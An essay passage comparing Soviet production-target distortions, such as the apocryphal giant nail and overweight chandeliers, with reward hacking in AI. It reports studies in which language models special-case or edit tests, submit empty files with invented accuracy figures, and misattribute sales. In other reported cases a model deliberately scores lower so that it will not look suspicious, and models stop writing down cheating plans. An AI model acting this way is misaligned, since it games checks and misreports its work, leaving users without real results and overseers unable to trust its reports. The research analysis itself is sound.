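There is no good reason to believe that a Soviet factory ever met its plan with one giant nail. The earliest known source is a joke, and the writers who cite a source for the giant nail cite a cartoon. A giant nail would also have been a poor way to cheat. To meet a hypothetical monthly plan of 100 tonnes, a factory would have needed a nail about 16 metres long and a metre thick. Nail machines cut and shape wire, so the factory would have had to cast or forge this one with equipment it probably did not own. The same weight of ordinary large nails would have counted just as much toward the plan, and builders would have taken them.

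It is still unclear whether a nail factory changed sizes when its target changed. The incentive was real and the Kuibyshev story fits it, at least if machine time was scarce. But the evidence is a single unsourced paragraph in a foreign magazine, and the later versions add no witnesses. A plan or a complaint from the builders in the regional archives could settle the question, as could a Soviet newspaper report naming the plant. Until such evidence appears, the story is best told as an unverified report from 1957.

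There is much better evidence that targets set by weight or number distorted the sizes of goods, and it does not depend on nails. The Tambov plant, Khrushchev's speech and Nove's steel sheet all support the claim for weight targets, and Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* also describes a general problem with rolled metal. The boys' shoes are almost the only evidence for number targets, even though, for nails at least, the incentive to make things small was stronger than the incentive to make them heavy.

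## How AI safety writing uses the Soviet cases, and where the comparison holds

Undersized Soviet shoes also appear in AI safety writing. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, has a reference page called *Goodhart's Law*, in which Bloom and Nesov describe a factory that was graded on how many shoes it produced and soon began making more of them in tiny sizes. They call these shoes useless, although boys could presumably have worn the ones in Kelleher's account. Bloom and Nesov conclude that it would be dangerous to have a powerful AI system optimise a proxy for what people care about, because the proxy would stop being a good measure of it. A version of the page on LessWrong, a related discussion forum, adds that a proxy only partly describes the real goal, and that an optimiser pursues the whole proxy, including the parts nobody wanted.

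Writers on LessWrong have also told the nail story as fact and built a general argument on it. In this argument, superiors have a goal, G, that they cannot define, so they set a target, G*, that has usually correlated with it. A few subordinates recognise G and suggest a better target, but most pursue G*. Because G* is simpler and more explicit, people who pursue it alone gain an advantage over those who try to serve both, and the correlation weakens until it disappears.

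The Soviet record supports the early steps of this argument better than the last one. Directors lost pay when they missed the plan, whatever the quality of their goods. But steel output in tonnes remained a rough guide to how much useful steel the country had. One reader objected that such stories are true but unrepresentative, and give people who laugh at them a false idea of Soviet inefficiency. Calling the nail story true is too generous, but the rest of the objection is fair. It barely weakens the claim that a proxy *can* fail, since the Tambov plant is enough to establish that. It is a stronger objection to the claim that a proxy *will* fail, because the economy grew for decades under gross output targets.

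The educational site AISafety.info is more careful with the nail story. Its page *What is Goodhart's law?* mentions the story only in a footnote and calls it "possibly fictional". The main text uses other examples, such as IBM programmers who wrote bloated code because the company paid them by the line. Without relying on the nail story, it then argues that training an AI system on a supervisor's approval may teach it to produce what the supervisor believes is good, even when the supervisor is wrong.

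A 2026 LessWrong post, *Reward Hacking at the 1937 World's Fair*, applies the comparison much more broadly, saying that many consider the Soviets "history's greatest reward hackers". Its examples include an inefficient army and unwilling allies as well as output measured by weight. Commenters replied that this stretched the term "reward hacking", since it was unclear who the agent was, what the reward was and whether anyone had obtained much of it. Those questions have clear answers for a lamp factory whose plan is set in tonnes, but not for Soviet foreign policy.

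### An exact statement of the shared problem

In the usual comparison, the planner corresponds to the designer of an AI system, the success indicator to the reward, the factory to the system the designer trains, and the customer who wanted a lamp to the user.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total reward that the policy can be expected to earn. A proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which:

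J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real result worse. In the earlier lamp example, switching from light lamps to heavy ones raises the score from 1.5 to 6 tonnes and cuts the number of homes supplied from 300 to 200. Tonnage is therefore hackable if the goal is to supply as many homes as possible. It would be safe if the factory could make only one model, because every extra tonne would then mean more lamps.

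Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show when a designer can safely leave something out of a reward. Suppose three clean rooms are equally valuable. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, raising its score never reduces the number of clean rooms. If it earns a point only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out, combined, matters no more than any single thing left in. Soviet planners specified at most 3 per cent of the varieties factories made, so they had little hope of meeting this condition.

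Their main result is that if a system can choose any policy, including policies that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy is unhackable because it gives no guidance. In the lamp factory, the "normed value of processing" was close to a constant proxy, since it gave light and heavy lamps the same credit for the same labour.

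The definition is deliberately strict. A target counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, however unlikely anyone is to make it and however little harm it would do. A hackable target can therefore still do a great deal of good. Skalse and colleagues illustrate a typical case, in which the true reward rises with the proxy at first and falls only later.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

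- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for luck and error. A ministry that promoted the directors with the best results would promote some who merely had easy plans.
- **Extremal:** the link holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A somewhat heavier lamp may be sturdier, but one weighing many poods is just heavy.
- **Causal:** the person using the measure changes something that breaks the link, as a teacher does by altering pupils' marks.
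- **Adversarial:** someone else, with different goals, breaks the link.

The chandelier case is mainly adversarial and fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In a cobra effect, someone pays for a high score, and the person being paid raises it by changing something the payer had treated as fixed. A production target in tonnes works tolerably if the weight of each chandelier stays the same, but the factories made them heavier.

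False reporting is the simplest form of cobra effect, since the manager changes only the recorded figure. In the ratchet effect, managers held output down because a good year would have raised the next target. This comes closest to adversarial misalignment, in which an agent acts on a measure knowing how someone else will use it, but the fit is loose because these managers gained by keeping a number low.

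All three Soviet behaviours therefore involve people with aims of their own, but an AI system can fail without having aims. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This looks more like an extremal failure, because recognising the hospital worked on the training data and failed elsewhere. Someone who knew only the Soviet stories might wrongly conclude that a system without motives was safe.

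### How language models respond to flawed tests

Language models now work as agents that write code and use software tools, so researchers can give them a flawed measure and watch what they do. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any solution that passed had broken the rules.

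In the version that altered one expected answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of shorter programming puzzles. One common method was special-casing. If a test wrongly treats 7 as not prime, for example, the model writes a program that gives the wrong answer for 7 and the right answer for every other number. Special-casing is the closest match to the heavy chandelier, because the program is a real product that the model has changed to suit the measure. Other models mostly edited the tests, which is more like tampering with the factory's scales.

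A case in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) more closely resembles false reporting. One task was to train and evaluate a small prediction model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and worked out that it would never open the file containing the prediction model, so it submitted an empty file with made-up but plausible accuracy figures. The farms in Ovruch needed a cooperative procurement office to certify potatoes that did not exist, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed only a checking program that didn't open the file.

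*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a sales quota in one of its eight settings. On the last day of the quarter, a model acting as a sales agent had too few valid sales to reach its target. It could reach the target by logging a colleague's sale as its own or by confirming a sale with too large a discount. Every frontier model tested gamed the measure at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit brought the rate of gaming in the sales setting close to zero.

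The cheating rates in these experiments depend heavily on the design. An honest model could not pass the altered tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so GPT-5's rate of 76 per cent does not estimate how often it cheated in ordinary work. Thaman's tasks had honest solutions, and the 13 models' exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Rates rose when Thaman made the honest route harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent, which is too small a change to be significant alone, but none of the 13 models' rates fell. The invented lamp factory faced a similar constraint, since it could not reach its target with light lamps.

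Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether cheating spreads. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

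This recalls the tank factory in Chelyabinsk, whose false reports regional party leaders knew about and tolerated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and the labels did make a difference. But a copied cheat also gives an agent a method that works, and many agents used one even when the record marked it as rejected. The Soviet peak of 1960 probably also had another cause, since Khrushchev's meat campaign put many provinces under pressure at once.

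None of these experiments reproduces the ratchet effect, since no one raised a model's next target after a good result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that contains a partial parallel. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Soviet managers who invented output may have claimed only slightly more than 100 per cent of the plan for the same reason.

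### Managers and trained systems

Soviet managers had their own goals before they were offered bonuses, and they wanted the money to pursue them. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward shapes how the system tends to behave, whether or not the system wants anything. Rogero mentions a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. The boat could do this without any knowledge of what a race was, whereas a director who ordered heavy chandeliers surely knew that lamps were meant to give light.

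The analogy is seriously weak for simple systems like the boat. Hoarding, pleading for lower targets and stopping just above plan all require some foresight about what superiors will do. The boat has no such foresight, so a designer has no reason to expect these behaviours from it.

The difference in how reward works also makes some AI cases worse. A director who stopped earning a bonus for tonnage would have had little reason to go on making heavy lamps, but a trained system can keep a habit after training ends. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, on tasks outside that training. The models gamed the measure 32 to 170 per cent more often after the reinforcement learning. Thaman found a bigger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same base, with rates of 0.6 and 13.9 per cent, although their training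 also differed in other ways.

A system in training can also search far more widely than a factory director could, trying many thousands of approaches and repeating whatever scores well. A director had a few product lines and one plan period at a time, and professional pride or angry customers might have discouraged gaming the quota. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful. If they are right, the Soviet cases understate the problem.

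Unlike Gosplan, however, AI developers can record every action, repair a test and run the same task again. Thaman cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by restricting access to files and checking results more strictly, with no significant loss of performance. This advantage over Gosplan shrinks where developers cannot easily check the work, and Rogero notes that more capable models also find more ways to cheat on hard tasks.

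Fear of punishment may be a smaller difference between Soviet managers and AI models than it seems. Managers hid their reserves because planners would have taken them. Rogero reports that when developers penalise plans to cheat that appear in a model's written reasoning, the model may keep cheating but stop writing the plans down. Training can explain this without fear, because it discourages written plans that lower reward and still strengthens any cheating that earns reward.

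A more useful difference is that Soviet directors could bargain for a lower target, while a model usually has to accept the task it gets. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate in the version with openly contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The option worked partly because the experiment did not reward false complaints. If training rewarded models for flagging tasks as impossible, it might teach them to exaggerate, as Soviet directors did when they asked for supplies.

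### Do models know what is wanted?

A model that understands the intended task and games the measure anyway resembles the Soviet managers in an important way. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports this comparison. In it, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported that models showed awareness that their behaviour went against users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. The disavowals are weak evidence by themselves, because training may have rewarded models for giving that answer.

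Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, relied on behaviour instead. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

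The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's behaviour therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. This is much like a director who knew that the ministry wanted better machines but kept making the ones that earned the bonus.

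*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports less sign of such understanding. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching the internet for the solution. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Thaman's results are also mixed. Of the exploits by models that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent came with an explicit justification, but the models often presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

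Recent models are therefore, at least sometimes, closer to Soviet managers than the boat was. The o3 experiment is the best evidence for this, although it tested unfinished versions of one model, with beliefs the researchers had planted. It also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that treat approval as an end in itself and models that use it to protect some other aim. Soviet managers sought approval for the second reason, since they had families to feed and careers to protect. These experiments don't establish that the models have comparable interests.

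### Does an illustration have to be true?

A defender of the nail story could say it was meant to help people remember that a system may do what they measure instead of what they want, not to serve as a historical precedent. A fable can teach that lesson as well as a case from an archive can. This is a good defence of AISafety.info's footnote. The definition of a hackable proxy does not depend on Soviet history.

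Claims about how often proxies fail or how bad the results are need real cases, so the defence does not cover them. The giant nail is also an imperfect illustration, because anyone can see that it is useless. Khrushchev's overweight machine frames, which could pass for good engineering, more closely resemble a program that passes all its tests and gives a wrong answer only where a test required one.
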